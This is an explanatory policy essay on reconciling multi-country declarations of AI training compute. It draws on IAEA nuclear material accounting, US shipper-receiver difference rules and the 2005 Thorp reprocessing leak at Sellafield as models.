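# Reconciling mismatched cross-border declarations: nuclear and chemical arms control as a model for totalling AI training compute

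## Why several states' declarations might have to be added into one AI training total

Arms control agreements often require states to make declarations, which are formal reports to an international body on the quantities or activities an agreement covers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. As part of these checks, it compares what one party says it shipped with what another says it received. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, a separate body compares one state's export figures with another's import figures. The figures often disagree, in many cases for innocent reasons, and each regime has had to work out which disagreements to pursue.

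Researchers have proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) that would also need declarations, in this case of how much computing a developer uses to train one model. If the computers are in several countries, each country's declaration would cover only its own share, and an international body would have to add the partial reports to get a total. Whether the methods of nuclear and chemical arms control would help depends on how comparing reports differs from adding them.

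### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists of billions of numbers, called parameters. Computers set these parameters by working through a large body of data and making small adjustments as they go. This process, from start to finish, is called a training run. *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) describes the usual order: perhaps some small experimental runs, then a large pre-training run that gives the model its general capabilities, then fine-tuning and other improvements.

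Engineers measure computation, or "compute", in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. FLOP measures an amount, like litres, rather than a speed, like litres per minute. The training-run total is all the compute used to train one model, wherever the computation takes place.

The Commission gives developers two ways to estimate that total. One starts from the hardware:

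C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is each chip's theoretical peak in operations per second, and U is the fraction of that peak it reaches in practice. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The other method estimates C from the size of the model and its training data. For many large language models, C is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

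These methods require different information. The owner of a data centre knows how many chips it has and how long a customer used them, but may not know how many parameters the customer's model has. The developer knows both the chip use and the parameter count. Two honest parties could therefore use different methods to measure the same work and arrive at somewhat different numbers.

Compute from several sites is easy to add up. When the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission tells developers to apply the hardware formula to each period separately and sum the results. The same procedure would work for separate buildings. FLOP from different sites can be summed, unlike test scores, which is a practical argument for limiting compute instead of what a model can do. This does not make compute a good measure of danger, and the Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality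 and capabilities".

Deciding what belongs in the total is harder. The Commission's general rule for the most powerful models is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of artificial training data for private use and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The developer need not count safety evaluations or failed experiments whose results it throws away. If the artificial data comes from a data centre in another country, the government there might sincerely report that no training took place on its territory, which would make the total too low. Or it might report every chip-hour the developer bought, including evaluations and failed experiments, which would make the total too high. States that want to add their figures need a single counting rule that covers such details.

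### Host state and home state

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres effectively act as one. For example, a developer based in one country could train a single model in data centres in two others. The two countries where the data centres stand are the host states, and the developer's own country is the home state.

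A host state can send officials into the data centre and question the operator, but it cannot see what the same developer is doing abroad and may not know that the work at the site is part of a larger training run. The developer's home state has no such access to machines on foreign soil, but it has legal authority over the developer, the only party that knows the total compute. Either state could make the declaration, and it matters a good deal whether an agreement requires one of them or both to do so.

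### The thresholds now in law

Some governments already use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). The model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding this threshold or learning that it will. Since developers allocate their chips well in advance, the duty can arise before training is complete. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold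 a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dated from 2023 and which tens of models would pass within months.

California's Senate Bill 53 (text in the AI legislation database AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That count includes both integer and floating-point operations, and it covers later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original run. The bill does not mention synthetic training data. The same model could therefore have different totals under California and EU rules. A developer of a covered model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. The report must give details such as the release date and intended uses, but it need not include a compute figure.

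One of these laws is regional and the other belongs to a single US state. Both place their duties on the developer, wherever its data centres are. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, including a company based outside the Union. The developer already has the total, so nobody has to combine reports from several governments. Neither law limits training compute, so a company may train a model far above 10^26 FLOP if it meets the resulting obligations.

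This leaves regulators dependent on what developers tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including claims about compute. The problem is worse between states that distrust each other, because a developer's home state may want it to succeed.

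No international compute limit is in force, and in early December 2026 governments were still arguing about whether to have an international AI safety body. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has kept pressing for an agreement despite American resistance, and has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for a body to monitor AI safety. China does not oppose international oversight within the United Nations, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The UN has two new AI bodies, but *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their task as assessing evidence and building agreement between countries. On 3 December Canada's AI minister told reporters that a global safety board needed to be set up very quickly, according to *AI minister says need for global tech stability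 board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026).

Only proposals exist so far. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, though they concede that the political will for it is missing. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests that national rules could include usage reports from data centres, with an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor the national regimes. This proposal is closer to the present problem, because such an agency could receive reports from many host states about parts of the same run. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists the size of a developer's training compute as a candidate for international verification.

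Other proposals would limit something other than compute. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, discusses a call by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for developers to agree on common limits to capability, and asks how anyone would measure such limits and who would monitor them. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but who would monitor either kind of limit remains unsettled.

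### Matching and summing

An international body can do two quite different things with a pair of declarations. It can match them, which means comparing two reports of one transfer to see whether they agree. Or it can sum them, which means adding reports of different parts to obtain a whole. The effect of an omission is not the same in the two cases:

| Operation | What the states declare | What the body finds |
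|---|---|---|
| Matching, with an omission | Exporter: 100 tonnes. Importer: 70 tonnes | A mismatch of 30 tonnes |
| Summing, with nothing left out | State A: 7 × 10^25 FLOP. State B: 5 × 10^25 FLOP | A total of 12 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Summing, with an omission | State A: 7 × 10^25 FLOP. State B: nothing | A total of 7 × 10^25 FLOP and no mismatch |

The importer's missing 30 tonnes come to light because the exporter had its own reasons to record the same quantity, but nobody else reported state B's missing FLOP, so there is no second figure to compare. If the agreement allowed 10 × 10^25 FLOP per run, the true total would exceed the limit while the declared total would be well below it, and rechecking the addition would not reveal the breach. Summing also fails to reveal the opposite error. If state B and the country where the data centre's owner has its headquarters both declare the same 5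 × 10^25 FLOP as if they were separate parts, the total is too high, and again no two figures conflict.

The obvious remedy is paired declarations, in which two parties report each part of the training so that the body can compare their figures before totalling the parts. The home state could require its developer to say how much training took place in each country, then pass those figures to the body. For the part in state B, the body would have 5 × 10^25 FLOP from the home state and nothing from the host, which is an ordinary kind of mismatch in arms control. A less demanding rule would have the home state declare only the total. The body would still notice that 12 × 10^25 FLOP is more than 7 × 10^25, but it would not know which host state to ask.

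Paired declarations help only if the two reports are independent. If a developer hides a data centre from its own government and the host state doesn't declare it either, both reports are missing and there is no mismatch to detect. Two governments that collude can also avoid a mismatch. Even if nobody hides anything, when a developer trains in its home country, the home state is also the host state, so one government would supply both reports. For a developer that does most of its training at home, most of the total would depend on that government's word unless someone else could check it.

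### Reporting floor, discrepancy threshold and compute limit

Discussions of AI agreements use the word "threshold" for several different things, three of which need separate names. The reporting floor is the quantity below which a state need not declare anything, or need not give a figure. The discrepancy threshold is how large a difference between two reports must be before the international body asks about it. The compute limit is the most computation the agreement would allow for one training run.

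Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement sets the reporting floor at 10^24 FLOP per data centre, the discrepancy threshold at 10^25 FLOP and the limit at 10^26 FLOP. A host state declares 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP for part of a run and the home state declares 5 × 10^25. The difference of 0.5 × 10^25 is below the threshold, so the body asks no questions. Meanwhile the developer uses 60 other data centres for 9 × 10^23 FLOP each. Each is below the floor, so no state declares them, but together they account for 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than half the limit. With the home state's figure, the run totals 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP and breaks the limit, even though every state has followed the reporting rules. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to cheat would spread its work widely, and conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

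In these terms, the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is closest to a reporting floor, since crossing it creates a duty to notify. It is not a compute limit.

Neither of the existing laws has a discrepancy threshold, because neither involves comparing reports from two governments. This threshold would also be the hardest of the three to set. The European Commission accepts compute estimates with an error margin of 30% of the reported figure. That is reasonable for a company working out whether the law applies to it, but it causes problems when two reports have to match. If the true amount for one part of a run is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, estimates of 3.9 × 10^25 and 7.1 × 10^25 are both within the margin, but they differ by 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A discrepancy threshold below that gap would lead to queries to states that had done nothing wrong. If the threshold were above it, a host state could leave out 3 × 10^25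 FLOP, nearly a third of the limit in this example, without prompting a query.

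## Shipper-receiver differences in nuclear material accounting

Two honest nuclear operators can measure the same drum of uranium and get slightly different answers, and someone has to decide whether the difference matters. Their errors are usually around 1% or less, whereas compute estimates may be off by 30%, so a nuclear discrepancy threshold can be much tighter. The system also relies heavily on bookkeeping rules. For example, the receiver of a shipment must first record the shipper's figure instead of its own.

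The rules come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. A 1972 IAEA document, INFCIRC/153, is the model for the agreements these states sign. Each state keeps a national accounting system, and the IAEA checks the system's figures.

### How the receiver books a shipment

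Nuclear material accounting divides the nuclear industry into material balance areas. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines such an area as one where the operator can determine the quantity in every transfer in or out, and can take stock of what is inside when necessary. Most plants form a single area, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), but a large fuel factory or a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium and uranium from spent fuel, may have several. Reports to the IAEA include material that crosses an area's boundary, but not material that only moves within it.

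Operators keep these accounts by batch. A batch is a portion of material that the operator handles as one unit and describes with one set of specifications or measurements, such as a drum of powder or a group of identical fuel assemblies. When a batch enters or leaves an area, the operator tells the national authority, which must send the IAEA an inventory change report within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change took place or the operator established it.

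Suppose a shipper in one state declares a batch of 100.0 kg, and the batch reaches a plant in another state on 3 March. The receiver books 100.0 kg, and its state reports that figure by 30 April. On 12 May the receiver finishes its own measurement and gets 99.4 kg. It leaves the first entry alone and reports a second inventory change, the shipper-receiver difference. Paragraph 114 of INFCIRC/153 defines this as the quantity the shipper states for a batch minus the quantity the receiver measures:

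shipper-receiver difference = 100.0 kg − 99.4 kg = 0.6 kg

A positive difference is an apparent loss. The entry is dated from the measurement rather than the delivery, so this one is due by 30 June.

Copying the shipper's figure separates the question of whether a batch arrived from the question of how much it contained. The two states' reports of the transfer should agree exactly, and any difference in quantity is recorded on a separate line. If the receiver had recorded 99.4 kg instead, the reports would disagree, and the IAEA would have to work out whether the cause was a scale, a typing error or a different drum. The IAEA's glossary classes the separate line as an adjustment, as distinct from a correction, which fixes a mistake or replaces an earlier measurement with a better one.

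The drawback of this arrangement is that, until the second report arrives, the IAEA holds two matching declarations even though only one party has measured the material.

### How a difference enters the material balance

From time to time each operator takes a physical inventory, which means establishing how much material is actually in the area. The operator then compares the result with the books:

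book inventory = previous physical inventory + increases − decreases

material unaccounted for = book inventory − current physical inventory

The state reports the outcome to the IAEA within 30 days of the stocktaking. Material unaccounted for is negative when the operator finds more material than the books record.

Shipper-receiver differences count among the increases and decreases, so leaving one out changes the result. For example, the receiving plant might start the period with 50.0 kg, take in the batch above, ship nothing and find 149.4 kg at the next stocktaking.

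| | Difference reported | Difference ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Previous physical inventory | 50.0 kg | 50.0 kg |
| Receipt, at the shipper's figure | +100.0 kg | +100.0 kg |
| Shipper-receiver difference | −0.6 kg | none |
| Book inventory | 149.4 kg | 150.0 kg |
| Current physical inventory | 149.4 kg | 149.4 kg |
| Material unaccounted for | 0 kg | 0.6 kg |

In the right-hand column, the shortage appears to have happened inside the receiving plant, perhaps months after the delivery, but it could have arisen at the shipper's scale or on the road. The IAEA's handbook suggests that a fuel fabrication plant have separate areas for feed storage, processing and product storage, partly to keep these two kinds of shortfall from mixing.

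The left-hand column shows zero material unaccounted for only because the adjustment has already subtracted the missing 0.6 kg from the books. The books would look the same if an employee had removed that amount after the drum arrived but before it was measured. So someone has to examine shipper-receiver differences separately, even when the balance closes.

### Items and bulk material

The size of the difference an inspector should expect depends on the form of the material. At an item facility, such as most reactors, all the material is in discrete objects that stay intact while at the facility. The operator counts the fuel assemblies and checks their identities. The IAEA does much the same and takes some radiation measurements to confirm the contents. Material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other value indicates a problem, often an accounting mistake.

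Bulk facilities handle powders, liquids and gases. Some material sticks to the pipes, samples are never perfectly representative, and every scale has error, so a non-zero result is normal. The IAEA's glossary lists the expected uncertainty when an operator closes a balance, as a share of the material involved. It is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for uranium fuel fabrication and 1% for plutonium reprocessing, but 4% for separate scrap stores and 25% for separate waste stores. These values date from the 1970s and are based on operating experience at each type of plant.

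In bulk areas the IAEA also measures flows and stocks itself. This gives it a third figure, which matters when the shipper and the receiver share an interest in agreeing.

Shipper-receiver differences do not normally arise at power reactors, because most reactors account for their fuel at the shipper's values. A reactor operator can't open an assembly to weigh the uranium, so it copies the fuel factory's number. The importer's figure therefore matches the exporter's without being an independent measurement. Protection against loss comes from the count of assemblies, the identity check and the physical integrity of each assembly.

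The IAEA can tell the two situations apart because states attach a code to each batch to show where the figure came from. One code means that the operator measured the batch in its own area, and another means that the figure rests on measurements made elsewhere. An AI agreement would need something similar. If the host and home states both passed on the same FLOP figure from a developer, their declarations would match, but the second would add no information. Unlike matching figures for an intact fuel assembly, they would not be backed by a physical item. A count of chips resembles item accounting, but the amount of computation those chips performed is closer to a bulk quantity, and a receiver of computation has nothing left to remeasure.

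### Testing a single difference

Each measurement has a standard error, roughly the typical size of its random error. Suppose that the shipper's 100.0 kg and the receiver's 99.4 kg each have a standard error of 0.2 kg. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.283 kg

The observed 0.6 kg is about 2.1 times this. If nothing had gone missing and the errors followed a normal distribution, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

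A simple rule would be to query any difference above two standard errors, here 0.566 kg. That would catch this shipment, but also about one honest shipment in 22, so a plant with 25 honest deliveries would have a 69% chance of at least one false alarm. Even with better instruments, the rule would flag differences too small to matter for preventing a bomb. If the standard error were one gram, for example, a three-gram difference would be statistically significant.

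US regulations deal with this by adding a fixed mass to the statistical test. The mass depends on how dangerous the plant's material is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Material Control and Accounting Amendments* (2002) sorts plants into three categories. Category I starts at 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%. (Uranium-235 is the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share.) Category II covers smaller amounts of the same materials and larger amounts of uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. Category III includes the low-enriched uranium that most power reactors use.

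The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) is the US government's continuously updated text of its regulations. The rule for Category I is in the eCFR's *Quality assurance and accounting requirements*, and the others are in the eCFR's *Special Nuclear Material of Moderate Strategic Significance* and the eCFR's *Special Nuclear Material of Low Strategic Significance*. In the versions current in July and August 2026, an operator must pursue a difference that exceeds twice its standard error and also exceeds a fixed amount:

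| Category | Amount the difference must also exceed |
|---|---|
| I | 0.5% of the container, lot or shipment, or 50 g, whichever is larger |
| II | 200 g of plutonium or uranium-233, or 300 g of uranium-235 |
| III | 500 g of uranium-235 |

The rule is worded slightly differently for enrichment plants in the lowest category, where the difference must be "statistically significant" and above 500 g of uranium-235.

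If the example shipment is plutonium, the 600 g difference exceeds both thresholds, 566 g and 500 g, so the operator has to investigate. If it is uranium enriched to 4%, the missing 600 g contains only 24 g of uranium-235. The difference is just as unlikely to be due to chance, but 24 g is far below the 500 g threshold, so the operator may leave it alone.

This double test seems a sensible model for compute, with the fixed amount tied to the compute limit. But compute estimates have such wide margins of error that two standard errors would exceed any sensible fixed amount, so in practice measurement error alone would set the threshold.

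A threshold set in standard errors also gives operators a reason to measure poorly or overstate their errors. An operator that claims twice its true standard error doubles the difference it can attribute to measurement error. Nuclear regulators therefore limit uncertainty as well as differences. Under the eCFR text, a Category I plant must keep the standard error of its inventory difference, the US name for material unaccounted for, below 0.1% of its active inventory. The IAEA publishes target values for the errors an ordinary laboratory should be able to achieve, and it can test an operator by giving it reference standards to measure. Nothing comparable exists for estimates of training compute, where a developer's uncertainty may depend on how carefully it kept its logs.

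In some cases, a US receiver completes its part of the transaction report only if it finds a significant shipper-receiver difference, according to FindLaw's *Nuclear material transaction reports*. A blank then counts as agreement, so anyone who sees only the form cannot tell whether the receiver measured the material and agreed or never measured it. A Category II plant's own files contain the evidence, because the operator must document a comparison for every receipt and keep its records for at least three years. An international body that relied on blank forms would want the right to see those files.

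The IAEA's handbook advises national authorities to set their own limits for shipper-receiver differences and to specify what happens when a plant exceeds them. The IAEA does not impose the American numbers on other countries, so the exporter's authority and the importer's may apply different thresholds to the same shipment. Operators should investigate significant differences, and in extreme cases the state must inform the IAEA and submit a special report.

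### Adding small differences over time

Now suppose that the 0.6 kg shortfall recurs in 25 shipments. The differences add up to 15 kg. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the total grows only with the square root of the number of shipments:

√25 × 0.283 kg = 1.41 kg

The total is more than ten times its standard error. The difference for a single shipment was borderline, but chance can't plausibly explain the total for 25. Adding up the differences also exposes small, repeated thefts. If someone took 0.4 kg from every shipment, each difference would usually stay below the two-standard-error threshold of 0.566 kg, but after 25 shipments the missing 10 kg would be about seven standard errors.

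A badly calibrated scale at either plant could also explain the shortfall innocently. It would produce the same error in every shipment, so the errors would not be independent. In the extreme case where each party's 0.2 kg is a fixed bias that affects every shipment equally, the standard error of the total is 25 × 0.283 kg, or 7.1 kg. The 15 kg shortfall is then 2.1 standard errors, the same as the 0.6 kg shortfall in the first shipment. Settling the matter requires recalibrating the scales, because further shipments weighed on them would carry the same bias.

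The US rule for Category I plants requires the operator to add up the net shipper-receiver differences over six months for material that it measures with the same system. If the sum exceeds 0.1% of the total amount received, or one "formula kilogram" if that is larger, the operator must look for measurement bias and reduce it. A formula kilogram is 1 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 400 g of plutonium. For 25 shipments of 100 kg within six months, the limit would be 2.5 kg, which an average shortfall of just over 100 g per shipment would exceed. Tests of single shipments would not have detected that shortfall. The corresponding rules for the two lower categories don't require a six-month sum.

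The IAEA's cumulative shipper-receiver difference is the sum of shipper-receiver differences over several balance periods. Each difference keeps its sign, so a gain in one shipment offsets a loss in another and only a persistent tendency in one direction builds up. The IAEA also has a running total for material unaccounted for.

Compute declarations would need the same check because a training total is the sum of the amounts declared for each part of a run. If a developer assumes too low a utilisation for its chips, it will understate every part, and splitting the run among more countries will not average the error out. A body that checked each part separately could find every difference tolerable and still get the total badly wrong.

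### Significant quantities

The IAEA also needs to know roughly how much missing material would be dangerous. It uses a measure called a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. If the 15 kg in the example were plutonium, it would be almost two significant quantities.

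The IAEA uses the significant quantity, 8 kg for plutonium, to decide how closely to inspect, but a state still has to explain a loss of 7 kg. The 50 g in the US rule for Category I is 160 times smaller. Losses of one significant quantity can be hard to detect in large plants. With the 1% uncertainty that the glossary gives for plutonium reprocessing, a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium in a balance period has a standard error of 8 kg. To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability and a 5% risk of false alarm, the standard error would have to be about 2.4 kg, which at 1% uncertainty means handling only some 240 kg of plutonium per balance period.

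One remedy is to close the balance more often. In near real time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed running records and gives the IAEA access to them almost as they change, so less material passes through between balances. Seals and cameras also help because they do not depend on weighing the material. Large plants have nevertheless lost enough material that accounts could reveal the loss. At Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, shipper-receiver differences pointed to a leak before anyone found it in 2005.

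### Transfers between states

A state must be responsible for nuclear material at every moment of a cross-border transfer. Under paragraph 91 of INFCIRC/153, the exporting state keeps that responsibility until the importing state takes over, which must happen by the time the material reaches its destination. The two states agree on the exact point of handover. A country does not become responsible for a shipment just because it passes through its territory.

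Paragraphs 92 to 96 add notices to the ordinary inventory change reports. The exporter must notify the IAEA in advance of any transfer above one effective kilogram, a unit that gives less weight to uranium of low enrichment. This notice is normally due at least two weeks before the operator prepares the material for shipping. The importing state must also notify the IAEA by the time it takes responsibility for the material. If the IAEA will not safeguard the material at its destination, the exporter must arrange for the recipient to confirm within three months that it has accepted the transfer. Paragraph 97 requires a special report if a state believes that material has gone missing on the way or if the transfer is seriously delayed.

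An agreement on training compute would need an equivalent of paragraph 91 to settle which state accounts for each part of a run and when that responsibility begins.

The IAEA links each shipment to its receipt by comparing the shipper's and receiver's reports, a process called transit matching. The most informative public figures are about ten years old. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) reports that the IAEA was receiving about 900,000 reports of nuclear material transactions a year, about 500,000 of them for domestic or foreign transfers. The agency's software could automatically match about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of the foreign ones.

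The 25% means that IAEA staff had to look at the other three-quarters of international shipments, not that those shipments went missing. It is still a sobering number for anyone who expects paired declarations to be matched without manual review, given that nuclear exporters and importers have had decades of practice with standard forms and agreed codes. Gilligan and colleagues do not say how many transfers remained open after the staff had finished, but they mention that some stay unresolved for years or even decades.

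The causes are mostly mundane. For example, a receiver may give the batch a new name or enter its own weight when it should have used the shipper's. The same researchers describe a workshop exercise in which an imaginary state, Neptune, reports an export to a facility whose code belongs to a decommissioned plant. In another exercise, Neptune reports an export and learns two weeks later that the ship broke down and returned without delivering anything. The researchers conclude that inaccurate reporting delays the matching more than late reporting does.

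Some mismatches have a legal cause. *Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (2014) notes that states with comprehensive safeguards agreements must declare shipments and receipts within set periods, whereas nuclear-weapon states do so voluntarily. A nuclear-weapon state may choose to report a shipment that its counterpart does not, or leave out details that the matching software needs. This is a poor precedent for AI, where the countries with the most advanced developers would supply much of the data. If their declarations were voluntary and other countries' were mandatory, the gaps would tend to be in the countries where most of the computation took place.

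When a transfer stays unmatched, the IAEA writes to the states concerned. It sends a quarterly communication about imports and a statement twice a year, and asks for any follow-up information it needs. Gilligan and colleagues recommend that each national authority have a single contact point for these queries, with an e-mail address that stays the same when staff change, and that important trading partners talk to each other directly. They also suggest publishing the number of unmatched transfers by country in the IAEA's annual report on safeguards implementation, so that governments might give them more priority. An unmatched transfer is not by itself evidence of diversion, but the IAEA considers transit matching when it evaluates each state as a whole, according to *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness* (Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg, 2015).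 In rare cases, unresolved questions about a state's accounts can lead to a special inspection.

Reporting rules for equipment are lighter. Under the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that the IAEA has offered states since 1997, an exporting state reports its exports of listed nuclear equipment and non-nuclear materials every quarter. The importing state doesn't have to report the same deliveries, but it must confirm the exporter's information within 60 days if the IAEA asks. This greatly reduces paperwork, and an AI agency could similarly ask host states to confirm a home state's figures only for training runs that came near the limit.

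The list also shows how to write a reporting floor that is hard to evade. The IAEA's glossary sets the floor for heavy water and other deuterium compounds for use in a reactor at 200 kg of deuterium for any one recipient country in any period of 12 months. Consignments count together, so a supplier gains nothing by sending many small ones. Similarly, the floor for certain exports of uranium for non-nuclear purposes is ten tonnes a year, whether in one shipment or several. If an AI agreement defined its floor by developer and year rather than by data centre, the 60 small sites in the earlier example would no longer fall below it.

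However, the IAEA can ask an importer to confirm an export only if it has heard of the export. If neither the exporter nor the importer reports the transfer, it may go unnoticed for years, as Iran's 1991 import of uranium did.

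## Two nuclear mismatches that pointed to something real

Iran's uranium went unnoticed because the IAEA did not have two figures to compare. The operator of Thorp, on Britain's Sellafield site, had two figures that did not match. For about a month, its staff suspected that the calculation was wrong while dissolved nuclear fuel lay on the floor of a sealed cell.

### The leak at Thorp

Thorp opened in 1994 to reprocess spent fuel from British and foreign reactors. Machines cut up the fuel rods, nitric acid dissolved the fuel, and centrifuges removed leftover bits of steel. The solution then flowed into one of two 23-cubic-metre accountancy tanks, where operators weighed and sampled it to get the receiver's measurement of how much uranium and plutonium had arrived.

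The operator, British Nuclear Group, processed fuel in campaigns and calculated a shipper-receiver difference for each one. Its normal margin was ±0.45%, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine that published a detailed account of the report by the operator's board of inquiry. The leak affected three campaigns. A local protest group, Cumbrians Opposed to a Radioactive Environment, traced the fuel to reactors in three other countries, which would make these cross-border differences:

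| Campaign | Dates | Reported source of the fuel | Difference and when staff learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 July to 3 August 2004 | Dodewaard, Netherlands | 0.59%, around August 2004 |
| B | 9 September 2004 to 29 January 2005 | Beznau, Switzerland | 3%, on 17 March 2005 |
| C | 31 January to 25 February 2005 | Unterweser, Germany | 9%, on 14 April 2005 |

It is unclear which campaign a further figure of 3.9% belongs to. Nuclear Engineering International gives it as the final result for campaign A, which would mean the plant lost nearly 4% of the fuel in July 2004, when the board thought the pipe was only beginning to crack. Greenpeace International's *Leak of Radioactive Liquor in the Feed Clarification Cell at BNG THORP* (2005), a review by the consulting engineer John Large, instead gives 3%, 3.9% and 9% as successive results for campaign B. Either way, the differences from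 March onwards were more than six times the normal margin.

The accountancy tanks hung from rods so that operators could weigh them, and they swayed when jets stirred the liquor inside. After 11 years and about 800,000 cycles of movement, a feed pipe cracked where it entered one of the tanks. The leak became much worse around 15 January 2005. Because the liquor escaped just before it reached the tank, it was not included in the weight measured there, and the loss appeared as a shipper-receiver difference. If the pipe had broken after the tank, the receiver's measurement would have looked normal, and the loss would not have shown up until the plant's later material balance.

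The UK safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, investigated separately. *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, by Livens and Bodel, reports that the regulator put the leak at 83,000 litres, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. The operator's own calculation on 18 April 2005 gave about 19 tonnes of uranium. The plutonium alone came to 20 significant quantities. All the leaked liquid stayed inside the cell, which was designed to hold spills, and the operator recovered it that May.

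### Why staff did not act sooner

The accounts could not have revealed the leak quickly. Livens and Bodel note that the calculations could take over a month after a campaign ended, and that they were meant to show compliance with non-proliferation commitments, not to monitor the plant. Campaign B lasted 142 days and its result came 47 days later, so liquor that leaked in the first week did not show up in the accounts for about six months. The plant's safety case assumed that staff would detect any such leak within a few days by other means.

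The first warning was easy to dismiss. If ±0.45% represented two standard errors, as in the US tests, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 0.59% in fewer than one honest campaign in 100. That is unusual, but weak grounds for shutting down a plant. The difference did not concern safeguards staff, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), and even the board of inquiry saw its importance only in hindsight.

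But it was a good reason to look at other evidence. On 28 August 2004 a sample from the sump, the low point of the cell where spilt liquid collects, contained 50.1 grams of uranium per litre, when it should have contained none. The laboratory's computer link was down, so it faxed the result, and nobody entered it into the management system until the leak was discovered. Samples from a second sump showed 9 grams per litre in November and 61 in February, and the board found no sign that anyone had acted on them. If somebody had considered the August sample together with the 0.59%, the operator might have found the leak about seven months earlier.

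The 3% difference in March was far outside any plausible measurement error. An independent check confirmed it, but staff still blamed the complexity of the calculation. The safeguards department met on 22 March and concluded that the trouble was confined to campaign B, because early figures for campaign C showed no significant loss. The final difference for campaign C turned out to be 9%. The department sped up the final balances, but according to Nuclear Engineering International, the operations managers knew nothing of the department's growing concern until three high results had come in.

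Even then the plant kept running for several days. On 15 April someone requested a camera inspection for that weekend, with priority over production. The operations managers did not know the reason for the request and thought it was too much work for the weekend shift, so they postponed it until Monday. The plant shut down on 19 April, and the camera showed the liquor the next day.

The staff missed the signal from the plant's instruments because they were used to explaining differences away. The level gauge in the sump had shown a "low" alarm for 85% of its operating time since 2000, and supervisors treated low alarms as unimportant. On 15 January the gauge recorded a sudden rise of 8 cm, but it later stuck and gave a normal reading above a pool of leaked fuel. In its report, quoted by the environmental group Bellona, the regulator criticised a culture that seemed to "allow instruments to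 operate in alarm mode".

The evidence is weaker for the accounts. Paper shortfalls were not new at Sellafield. In February 2005 inspectors found nearly 30 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, according to the trade news site edie. But neither the account of the board's findings nor Livens and Bodel's study describes a run of large shipper-receiver differences at Thorp that had turned out to be mistakes. Staff blamed the paperwork because they were confident in the plant. They told the board that Thorp was new and had welded pipes, so a loss of this size could not be a leak. They held to this even though another pipe at Thorp had leaked for years before it was discovered in 1998. An internal investigation of that leak made 28 recommendations, mostly about monitoring the sumps, but nobody formally recorded whether the plant had carried them out.

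A tighter discrepancy threshold would therefore have helped little, since the March figure was already far above the existing threshold. A more useful rule would have required a physical check within days whenever a difference exceeded a certain size, whatever explanation the accountants preferred. An agreement on training compute could include the same rule, with an inspection of the data centre's logs as the physical check.

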